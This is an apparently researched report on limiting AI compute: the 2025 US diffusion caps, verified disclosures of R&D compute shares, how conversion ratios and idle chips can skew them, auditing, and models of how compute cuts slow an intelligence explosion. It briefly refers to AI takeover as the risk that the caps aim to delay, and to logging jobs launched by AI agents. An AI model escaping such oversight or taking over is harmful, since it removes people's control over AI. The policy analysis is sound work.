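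Astral Codex Ten prefers a rising ceiling to a fixed one because agreements between rivals tend not to last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The blog argues that if an AI deal is going to collapse eventually, the parties should use the time to make progress on safety, and that delay would also give any secret project longer to catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some of the same dangers but want a halt that could last for decades, with tight restrictions on research into algorithms as well as on training.

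The rising ceiling makes Plan A harder to check than a limit on chips. Inspectors would need to know which model was running and what it could do, and the technology for monitoring whitesites would take one to two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter preferred a variant called "Plan A*", in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips instead of building many new data centres. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly because chips were scarce. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the scenario's team, gives easier enforcement as one advantage of limiting compute in this way.

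### The US country caps of 2025

The United States has already written national caps on computing power into a rule. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls on AI chips. The United States decided on its own what other countries could buy from it, and the countries it restricted had not agreed to the caps.

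Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, explain that the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy without limit, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import advanced chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. In H100-equivalents, that is:

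790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100e

This is about 3% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Because the cap was set in TPP, faster chips used up more of it. The same allowance would have covered 19,750 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, or about 5,600 Rubins. A country that adopted American chip controls could have its allowance doubled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that it would normally approve export licences until a country reached its allocation and then refuse them. Small orders did not count towards the total, nor did chips that had arrived before 1 January 2025, when the official tally in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) began. The cap therefore limited additions to a country's stock, regardless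 of what the country already had.

Approved companies had their own allowances and could bring in much larger quantities. A cloud provider based in the United States or a close partner country could place up to 7% of its chips in any one capped country, so a provider with a million H100e could have put 70,000 in a country whose own allowance was 50,000. Approved companies from elsewhere could install up to about 320,000 H100e per country by 2027. Goujon and colleagues also point out that chips below the export-control threshold, including Nvidia's H20, did not count. Measured by TPP, about 333,000 H20s would have equalled the whole national allowance.

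Even the larger company allowance looked small to some critics. The law firm Steptoe calculated in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that the 2027 limit would use at most 0.2 gigawatts of power, while Goldman Sachs expected AI data centres to add 68 gigawatts of demand worldwide by then. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the limit applied to one company in one country. The 0.2 gigawatt figure also seems low, since 320,000 H100s would draw 0.46 gigawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per installed H100. But fixed limits do become outdated quickly in an industry growing this fast, and BIS itself declined to set country allocations beyond 2027.

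The caps never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, BIS said the framework would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status" (FDD, 2025). BIS still had to complete the withdrawal with a formal notice, and it promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). By April 2026 the government was encouraging sales, inviting companies to offer complete packages of American AI technology to other countries (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins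 Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports*, 2026).

The framework shows that officials can write a national cap in TPP and convert it into a specific number of chips. Officials never tried to enforce the cap, so the framework provides no evidence on whether they could have.

### What each kind of limit restrains

The designs place their limits at different points between a chip factory and a finished AI model.

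| Limit on | What it restrains | What it still permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | All the computing power a party can use | Any use of the chips, including full-time AI research | None of these three designs |
| New chips | Growth of the stock | Any use of the chips a party already has | The Diffusion Framework; the optional production cap in Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Size of undeclared clusters | Large secret training runs | Unlimited chips in declared sites, and many small clusters elsewhere | The 16 H100e rule |
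| Use | Large training runs or very capable models | Unlimited chips for permitted work | The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling; Plan A's capability ceiling |

A cap on total stock is the most direct use of the H100-equivalent. An equal cap would be hard to negotiate because the party with more chips would have to give some up or switch them off. A freeze on new chips is easier for the leading party to accept because it preserves the lead, but the other side might refuse it for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would join Plan A partly because it is behind and would welcome a tie, but a freeze would leave it behind.

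An annual allowance for new chips becomes a cap on total stock after a few years, because old chips wear out or become too costly to run. If each party could add 1 million H100e of new chips a year and each chip lasted five years, each party's stock would level off at 5 million H100e. A party that started below that level could grow for years, while the stock of a party that started above it would shrink.

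Neither kind of cap controls what the chips are used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 66% of its compute to improve AI capabilities when unrestricted and 20% when restricted. A stock cap alone would still let the company use 66%.

Limits on use address this directly and let people keep most of the benefits of existing hardware, but they require much more information. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research, even one that does not mention compute, requires verified reports of how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company could do the prohibited work on chips that nobody was monitoring. A limit on use therefore also depends on a reliable count of the chips.

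The tools for checking how chips are used are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a review by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the same effect, since it requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Until better tools exist, a limit on use could take as many chips out of service as a very low cap on stock.

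Limits on use also leave a party with its chips if it abandons the agreement. A declared site with 100,000 H100e could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours at 50% utilisation. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the benefits of keeping the chips probably justified the risk. Their draft instead relies on concentrating chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if necessary, and on the option to limit production. Plan A accepts a similar threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

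## How is the size of verified R&D compute worked out?

A cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research requires a way to measure that share, which cannot be read from any chip. Dean and Larsen propose that companies calculate the share from records of every job they run, publish the result, and let an outside auditor check it. They call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure. Their proposal addresses individual companies, but two governments could exchange the same kind of accounts under a treaty.

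### From a log to a percentage

The company keeps a database with an entry for every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip type, the time window and the chip-hours used. An entry for an R&D job also includes the owner, the code and the datasets. An entry for a customer's request includes the account, the model that answered and the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The company also keeps the full text, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it. Because AI agents can start jobs themselves, an R&D entry also records which agent launched the job and anything the job launched, so an auditor can trace automated work back to where it began.

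The company next converts chip-hours into H100e-hours. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one R&D job uses 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 243,000 H100e-hours. The same number of chip-hours on Amazon's Trainium2 would be only about 64,000 H100e-hours.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by purpose. The most important distinction is between capabilities work, which makes AI systems more capable, and everything else.

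Idle chips need separate treatment because they run no jobs and so don't appear in the log. They include spares kept ready for breakdowns, machines under repair and new racks not yet switched on. A company could estimate idle time by subtracting the logged hours from the hours its whole fleet could have supplied, which requires an accurate inventory of chips. Any job missing from the log would show up as idle time, so an auditor would have reason to look closely at a large idle figure.

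The result is a split like the two in the next table, which Dean and Larsen made up as illustrations. One is for a company working at full speed, and the other is for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
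| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figures of 66% and 20%. Of the 46 percentage points moved from capabilities work, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguards and 7 to non-capabilities R&D. This slows the company's research and more than doubles the compute available to its users.

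The amount of compute is the share multiplied by the size of the fleet. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. For a fleet of that size, 66% is about 1.15 million H100e and 20% is about 348,000. Over a two-week reporting period of 336 hours, the fleet could supply 585 million H100e-hours, of which the paced company would use 117 million for capabilities work.

### What the conversion ratio does to the share

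The whole calculation fits in one line:

R&D share = sum over R&D jobs of (chip-hours × conversion ratio) ÷ sum over the whole fleet of (chip-hours × conversion ratio)

Suppose a company has 100,000 older chips that count as 1 H100e each and 40,000 newer ones. The newer chips do all the R&D, the older ones serve customers, and everything runs for the full two weeks. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100e:

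- R&D: 40,000 × 336 × 2.5 = 33.6 million H100e-hours
- Customers: 100,000 × 336 × 1 = 33.6 million H100e-hours
- R&D share: 33.6 ÷ 67.2 = 50%

If each newer chip counts as 5 H100e, R&D compute rises to 67.2 million H100e-hours out of 100.8 million, or 67%. The chips and their jobs are the same in both calculations, but the company would exceed a 60% cap only in the second.

Real chips can produce a range this wide. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 4.04 H100e by 16-bit speed and 8.85 by Total Processing Performance. If the 40,000 newer chips were Rubins, the R&D share would be 62% by the first measure and 78% by the second.

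If the company swapped the jobs so that the older chips did the research, a higher ratio for the newer chips would lower the share, from 50% at a ratio of 2.5 to 33% at a ratio of 5. A company that wants a low share therefore benefits from a low ratio for its research chips and a high ratio for the chips that serve customers. The ratio makes no difference if the company owns only one model of chip, or if every model splits its time between research and other work in the same proportions.

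A California bill, SB 27, already has this problem. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. From April 2027 it would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI R&D, though the bill leaves the percentage blank for now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out that it counts operations and lets each developer decide how to measure them. A developer could choose the method, and assign chips to jobs, in whatever way gave the lowest R&D share. Developers with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this.

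Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders recalculate the total using other ratios. A list of ratios fixed in advance would stop companies from choosing their own, although no single ratio suits every kind of work.

The denominator also needs a rule for idle chips. Both columns of the table count them as part of the fleet, and leaving them out would raise the paced company's share from 20% to 21.5%. That difference is small, but counting idle chips gives a company an easy way to lower its share. A company with 100,000 H100e in use, 20,000 of them on capabilities work, could buy another 33,000 H100e, never switch them on, and lower its share from 20% to 15% without changing its research. Dividing by only the compute in use would prevent this.

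A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows more of that work as the fleet grows. The world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A company whose fleet grew at that rate could cut capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute and be back to its original amount of capabilities compute after 15 months, though it would still have far less than without the cap. An agreement meant to hold research at a fixed level would need a limit in H100e-hours as well as a percentage.

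### Which work counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen classify compute as capabilities compute if it is used to make AI systems more capable to any degree, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, making and filtering training data, training stronger models, and any inference that supports these activities. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute that the definition excludes.

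Safety research is often hard to separate from capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful, and this definition counts all of that work as capabilities R&D. The strict rule is easier to enforce because a company can't exempt a job by saying it is for safety. But a cap then also limits some of the safety research that an agreement is supposed to make time for.

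Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to a split before knowing how well safety techniques will work does little harm unless the safety work also advances capability. Fixed percentages are therefore riskiest for jobs that advance both, which are also the hardest to classify.

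Gan's model also shows why a lab's disclosure needs to give the full split of compute between safety research, capability research and customers. A lab can take extra compute for safety research from its customers, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, or from capability research, which delays them. The safety share would be the same in either case, so only the capability and customer figures would show whether the lab had slowed down.

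Internal inference is harder to sort because its purpose depends on who asked for the output and why. It includes evaluations, the coding agents that staff use, and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A coding agent might repair the company's payroll software and then write training code, using the same model on the same chips. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference into a capabilities part and a safety part, and define the safety part as whatever has no significant effect on capabilities, so the payroll work would count as "safety". The log helps by recording which R&D jobs an agent launched, but it is less useful when the agent contributes an idea that a researcher reads and then tests.

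Customer traffic is hard to classify when it is reported because the company may use it for R&D later. A conversation is ordinary service until the company trains a model on it, or on a paraphrase of it, and then the compute that produced it has contributed to R&D. The log has a field for this, but a company might decide to train on old conversations months after it reported them as customer service. Reports made every two weeks would then need correcting.

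Research that benefits a developer can also happen outside the company. Lifland and colleagues worry that under SB 27, start-ups could do AI research with a large developer's models, that the developer's cap would not cover this work, and that the results would reach the developer. The start-ups' requests would look like any other customer traffic in the developer's own accounts.

Even a perfect classification would count every hour of compute within a category equally, although some hours contribute more to progress than others. Epoch AI points out that training a model to reason often improves it more per unit of computation than other methods applied after pre-training. Two companies that both use 20% of their compute on capabilities could therefore progress at different speeds. A company under a cap would also drop its least productive experiments first, so the first cuts would slow its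 progress by a smaller percentage than they reduced its compute.

IFP defines pacing more narrowly. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from those activities to other uses, such as running models for customers. Ordinary research would not be counted. The auditor's job might not be easier, because the log would have to record how much of the research AI systems did themselves.

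### Publishing and auditing the split

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the split, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

A sample of thirty projects is small, but it would reveal large misclassifications fairly reliably. If a tenth of the compute in this category belonged under capabilities, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9³⁰). The chance would be 79% if a twentieth did, and 45% if a fiftieth did. Fresh samples every two weeks would raise these chances. Readers would still have to recognise a capabilities project from the company's own description. The sample also doesn't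 cover customer traffic, which is the largest category for the paced company.

Companies could first include the report in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law. Dean and Larsen want the report moved as soon as possible to documents in which false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures internally before signing them. It would not rule out deception by executives or by staff acting without their knowledge.

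An auditor then has to confirm the report, and few auditors could. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on AI companies, calls for rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors, credible oversight of them, and clear liability rules. It recommends that audits examine whole organisations, including how they use models internally, which is where the hardest classifications arise. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would not require independent verification of the reports that contain compute allocations until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime.

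Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure is too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to under-report. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They base this on an analysis of seven ways a disclosure could be wrong. They worry especially about compute outside the company's own records and about capabilities work filed under another heading. Both can happen without anyone intending to lie, since staff with a target to meet will tend to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour, so Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

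The 6% is therefore a judgement about how well the proposed safeguards would work, not an error rate measured in actual audits. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The figure is best treated as a design target until an auditor has tried the method on a real company, preferably while a second team tries to mislead the auditor.

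The effect of the 6% error also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company reporting 20% of its fleet as capabilities compute might really be at 21.2%. If it is six percentage points of the fleet, the company might be at 26%, which is 30% more capabilities compute than it reported. For a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, six points is about 104,000 H100e.

### Does every slowdown need these disclosures?

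Lifland claims that nearly every restriction on AI research, except simply switching the chips off, needs verified disclosures. The claim is based on an auditor's need to establish that the observed compute is doing what the company says and that the company has no other compute.

One alternative to a cap is a deployment lag, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes before a new model may help build its successor. To verify a lag, an auditor would have to tell internal jobs from external ones, confirm that no internal job was running the new model, and check that models already released to customers were not doing research whose results went back to the company. Lifland makes a similar point about rules that require safety measures. The usual penalty for not meeting them is a halt to the company's large training runs, and somebody then has to verify the halt.

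Lifland argues for slowing research on algorithms as well as large training runs. If a rule delayed only the training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods, which would accumulate unused. Capabilities could then jump when the next run went ahead, and another country could steal the methods in the meantime. Final training runs are easier to identify than thousands of small experiments, so slowing the experiments requires a much more detailed account of how a company uses its chips. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the overall argument.

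Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, has argued for blocking the internal use of new models rather than reallocating compute. In response, Lifland and Dean judged compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted under the usernames elifland and romeo, 2026). A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, once AI systems do most of the research. They would combine the two, but consider the choice close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

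The exchange suggests that Lifland's argument is stronger for disclosing chips and what runs on them than for disclosing how compute is split. To enforce a lag, an auditor needs a complete inventory of chips and a log of which model ran on each. The auditor doesn't need conversion ratios or the exact percentage of compute used for capabilities R&D, because even a small forbidden job breaks the rule. Lifland accepts that publishing the split is less essential than verifying it. A government that doubted whether anyone could define capabilities research could still adopt the inventory and the log.

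Another way to avoid much of the classification is to certify entire sites for inference only. Inspectors would check that the chips at a site ran only permitted models. The verification plan for the *AI 2040* scenario starts with this approach and adds verified training later, according to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026). Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only verification, because verified training, though technically harder, would allow some training to continue. Inference at these sites could still be R&D, since a permitted model could write code for its successor. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the model was working on, or the parties would have to permit only models too weak to help much.

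### How much does a smaller share slow AI progress?

Measuring R&D compute is worthwhile only if cutting it slows progress substantially. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors.) Larsen calls this modelling central to judging any limit on compute.

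R&D compute in the model covers experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs, and the 90% cut reduces all three in proportion. The model compares two versions of a company that has just reached some milestone in AI capability. One keeps its compute and staff frozen at their current level, while the other loses nine-tenths of its compute and is then frozen. The slowdown is how many times longer the second version takes to reach a later milestone. The sixfold slowdown is therefore relative to a company that has stopped growing, and it would be larger relative to one that kept adding chips.

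Capability in the model depends on effective training compute, E, which accumulates over time:

growth of E per year = T × S

T is training computation per year, and S is software efficiency, the value of each operation compared with one that uses 2025 algorithms. The pace of progress is the percentage growth rate of E, or T × S ÷ E. A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces this pace tenfold. The company keeps its existing models, because past training remains in E. Researchers keep improving S, so the pace partly recovers until E grows at the same percentage rate as S.

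The final slowdown therefore depends on how fast software improves with less compute. The model assumes that:

percentage growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas run out. If the compute cut reduces research effort by a factor r, the slowdown N settles at:

N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

When β is close to zero, ideas don't become harder to find and N equals r. When β is very large, software can hardly improve any further and progress slows by the full factor of ten. Between these extremes, the slower company has had longer to work on software by the time it reaches a given level of capability, so its algorithms are better than the faster company's were at that level. The better algorithms make up for some of the missing hardware, but further improvements are also harder to find.

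Interviews and surveys behind the model suggest that ten times more experiment compute currently yields about 2.5 times more research effort, so r is about 2.5. With β set to 1, N is then the square root of 25, or 5. During an intelligence explosion, AI labour would be plentiful, so research would depend more heavily on compute for experiments. If r rose to 4, N would be about 6.3.

The published estimate comes from simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random from ranges the modellers considered plausible. With those quantities at their median values, the slowdown factor varied only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI was when the cut came. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody has measured well. Some also comes from how much extra compute speeds up research, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.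 They also treated all training as one continuous run. The true slowdown might be somewhat larger, because companies sometimes restart training from scratch, which would take far longer on a tenth of the compute.

The cut in the example disclosures, from 66% to 20%, divides capabilities compute by 3.3 rather than ten. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, this one would slow progress about 2.5-fold (1.9 to 2.9 across the 80% interval), and a cap of 15% would slow it about 3.2-fold. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, but they would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

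Other models give different numbers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a tenth of the compute, software progress would be 2.8 times slower. If the researchers were AI agents running on the same reduced supply of chips, labour would also fall tenfold, and progress would be ten times slower. The sixfold estimate lies between these cases. Tadepalli also applied the formula to an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, that attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. AI's share fell below 50% after Tadepalli accounted for the extra R&D compute that Anthropic would have added at the same time. If that is right, restricting R&D compute would restrain more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

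*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at slower growth in compute instead of a sudden cut. It predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete. This result assumes that AI systems cannot set off runaway progress by improving software alone, which the paper calls contestable. If they can, limits on compute would restrain AI less than predicted during the period when limits mattered most.

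Past innovations give some reason to doubt that compute caps would have large effects. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much. But in the same data, the compute required for innovations that needed significant resources doubled every year, so a fixed cap would affect more of them over time. The study covers only pre-training and considers which ideas researchers could have developed under a cap. The sixfold estimate also includes the time it takes to turn ideas into a trained model, which partly explains why it is higher.

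All these estimates assume that the restriction lasts. In the example disclosures, a company that abandoned its 20% limit and went back to 66% would have 3.3 times as much capabilities compute as soon as it reassigned the chips. Tom Davidson, whom Larsen cites, calls such chips "dry tinder" and objects to Plan A because it would build up a large stock of them.

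## Why can two fleets with the same count do different amounts of work?

A fleet of 100,000 Nvidia H100s and a fleet of 40,000 newer GB300s both count as about 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) when measured by 8-bit speed, because a GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on that measure. The two fleets should be roughly equal in training, where arithmetic speed matters most. But the GB300 fleet would have about ten times the capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. This figure follows from an Epoch AI estimate that one GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, cited in Nexithon Technologies' article on AI hardware, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

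Two fleets with the same count can do different amounts of work because a peak rate measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, store them and exchange them with other chips, and its software has to keep the arithmetic units supplied with work. The effect of arithmetic speed depends on the job, since arithmetic is the slowest part of some jobs and hardly affects how long others take.

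### Why writing text depends on memory

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are stored in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. To write one token, a chip running a simple model reads every weight and performs about two operations with each. As Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, each token depends on all those before it, so the chip must finish one token before starting the next. It therefore reads the whole model again for every token.

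Take a model with 50 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 50 gigabytes in total. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second from its memory and perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For one token, the two parts of the job take:

- Reading the weights: 50 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0149 seconds, or 14.9 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 100 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion = 0.05 milliseconds

The arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory would count as 2 H100e but would still generate only about 67 tokens per second for this user.

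Operators avoid much of this by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to generate a token for each user, so the amount of arithmetic grows while the amount of reading stays the same. With about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the chip is fully used.

Long conversations make it harder for a chip to serve many users at once efficiently. For each user, the chip stores intermediate results from the conversation so far in a key-value cache. It has to read that user's cache for every new token it generates for them, so serving more users at once doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per token. The caches also take up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

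Training and reading a prompt differ from writing an answer because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the H100 in the example needs 404 milliseconds for arithmetic and the same 14.9 milliseconds to read the weights, so a chip with faster arithmetic finishes sooner. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHIPSMORE*, which proposes a new chip design, that a chip optimised for reading prompts may therefore be underused when it writes the answer.

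How fast a fleet trains a large model also depends on the links between its chips. Thousands of chips work on the same model, and they must regularly share the corrections each one calculates. If a chip had to send 50 gigabytes of corrections over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer would take one second. Engineers try to run the next calculations during the transfer, but if the links are too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle until it finishes.

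### The H20

Nvidia's H20, built to fit under the US export thresholds, counts as 0.15 H100e by Total Processing Performance (TPP). But its memory is better than the H100's, with 96 gigabytes of space instead of 80 and a reading speed of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The next table applies the 50-gigabyte example to both chips and shows the theoretical maximum tokens per second, totaled over all users.

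| Job | H100 | H20 | H20 as a multiple of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long prompt | 19,790 | 2,960 | 0.15 |
| Writing for 1 user | 67 | 80 | 1.19 |
| Writing for 32 users, short conversations | 2,144 | 2,560 | 1.19 |
| Writing for 512 users, short conversations | 19,790 | 2,960 | 0.15 |
| Writing for as many long conversations as fit | 2,512 | 2,960 | 1.18 |

The last row assumes that each conversation needs half a gigabyte of cache. After loading the model, the H100 has room for 60 such conversations and the H20 for 92. The H100 spends most of its time reading memory, so its much faster arithmetic units don't help.

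An H20 can do the work of 0.15 to 1.19 H100s, depending on the job. The nearly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as about 224,000 H100e by computing speed, but they could do the work of nearly 1.8 million H100s when serving long conversations.

US officials eventually stopped relying on TPP alone. By October 2025, the H20 needed an export licence for China and the government had approved only limited quantities, even though the chip's TPP had not changed, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) describes a newer test that sets thresholds for both a chip's TPP (21,000) and its memory bandwidth, or reading speed (6,500 gigabytes per second).

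Two other chips that Nvidia hoped to sell to China show why the second number matters. The B30A is half of a B300, and IFP calculates that its TPP is almost double the H100's. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations. The B30A would be better for training, while the H200 could be better at writing text for a few users at a time. The Trump administration declined to allow sales of the B30A, then announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200. The H200 is below both thresholds, and the B30A exceeds the TPP threshold.

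### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, offers an alternative to comparing chips by peak speed. Its Inference Performance Index uses chips' memory and the links between them, as well as their arithmetic speed, to estimate how much agent work each chip could do on the same workload. The index is measured in GB300-equivalents, and an H100 scores about 0.04.

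The index distinguishes three quantities that benchmarks often mix together: the number of requests a chip handles at once, the speed at which each user receives tokens, and the total tokens the chip produces per second. An operator can usually raise the total by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer. A comparison between chips is therefore of little use unless it states how fast the service must be for each user.

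Links between chips have a large effect on the index. Nvidia sells the same type of chip in groups of eight and in racks of 72, with fast connections inside each group. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a chip in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of one in a group of eight. A large model has to be spread over many chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token, and these exchanges are slower between groups than within one. An inspector who recorded only the number and type of chips would miss this difference.

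Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch's data on chip sales to estimate that capacity grew 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. The ratio of these figures implies that the average H100e in the world's fleet could run about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. A cap on inference measured in H100e would have loosened by the same amount, even if everyone complied with it.

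This matters for limits on research as well as limits on serving customers, because agents now do some of the research. A company with a mixed fleet and a cap on R&D compute in H100e could run its research agents on GB300s and serve customers with H100s. Its research agents would then do about ten times as much work per counted unit as they would on H100s.

The index models what chips should be able to do, and results on actual hardware vary. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 only 1.4. The ratio is 41, even though the H200 is better at inference than the H100, which Epoch used for comparison. NVIDIA puts the GB300's advantage per megawatt over the H200 at up to 15 times on a model with 1.6 trillion weights and up to 80 times on one with 2.8 trillion.

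Memory size probably explains much of the jump from 15 to 80. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model takes up 800 gigabytes and fits, but the larger one takes up 1,400 and doesn't. A rack of 72 GB300s has over 20,000 gigabytes, enough for either. The maker's figures are best cases, but all three comparisons suggest that a ratio of 2.5 between the GB300 and the older chips is far too low for agent work.

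### Software and utilisation

Two fleets of identical chips can do very different amounts of work because their utilisation differs. Shafiq and Biewer give a typical utilisation of 35% to 50% for well-optimised workloads and as little as 10% to 20% for others, so at the extremes one fleet could do five times as much work as the other. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, and the cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50% on Nvidia's H100 generation.

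The gap tends to be wider on chips that developers know less well. Meta, which has years of software written for Nvidia hardware, moved some of its training to AMD's MI350X. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers got up to 1.5 times as much training work from the chips as they had by simply transferring their existing models. They redesigned the models to use the MI350X's larger memory, which is 1.6 times that of Nvidia's B200, wrote a program to predict the fastest way to run each calculation, and used AI agents to convert and tune code.

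The factor of 1.5 may not apply to language models, which have a different structure from these recommendation models. Still, a conversion ratio measured just after the transfer would have been up to a third too low for the same chips after the redesign.

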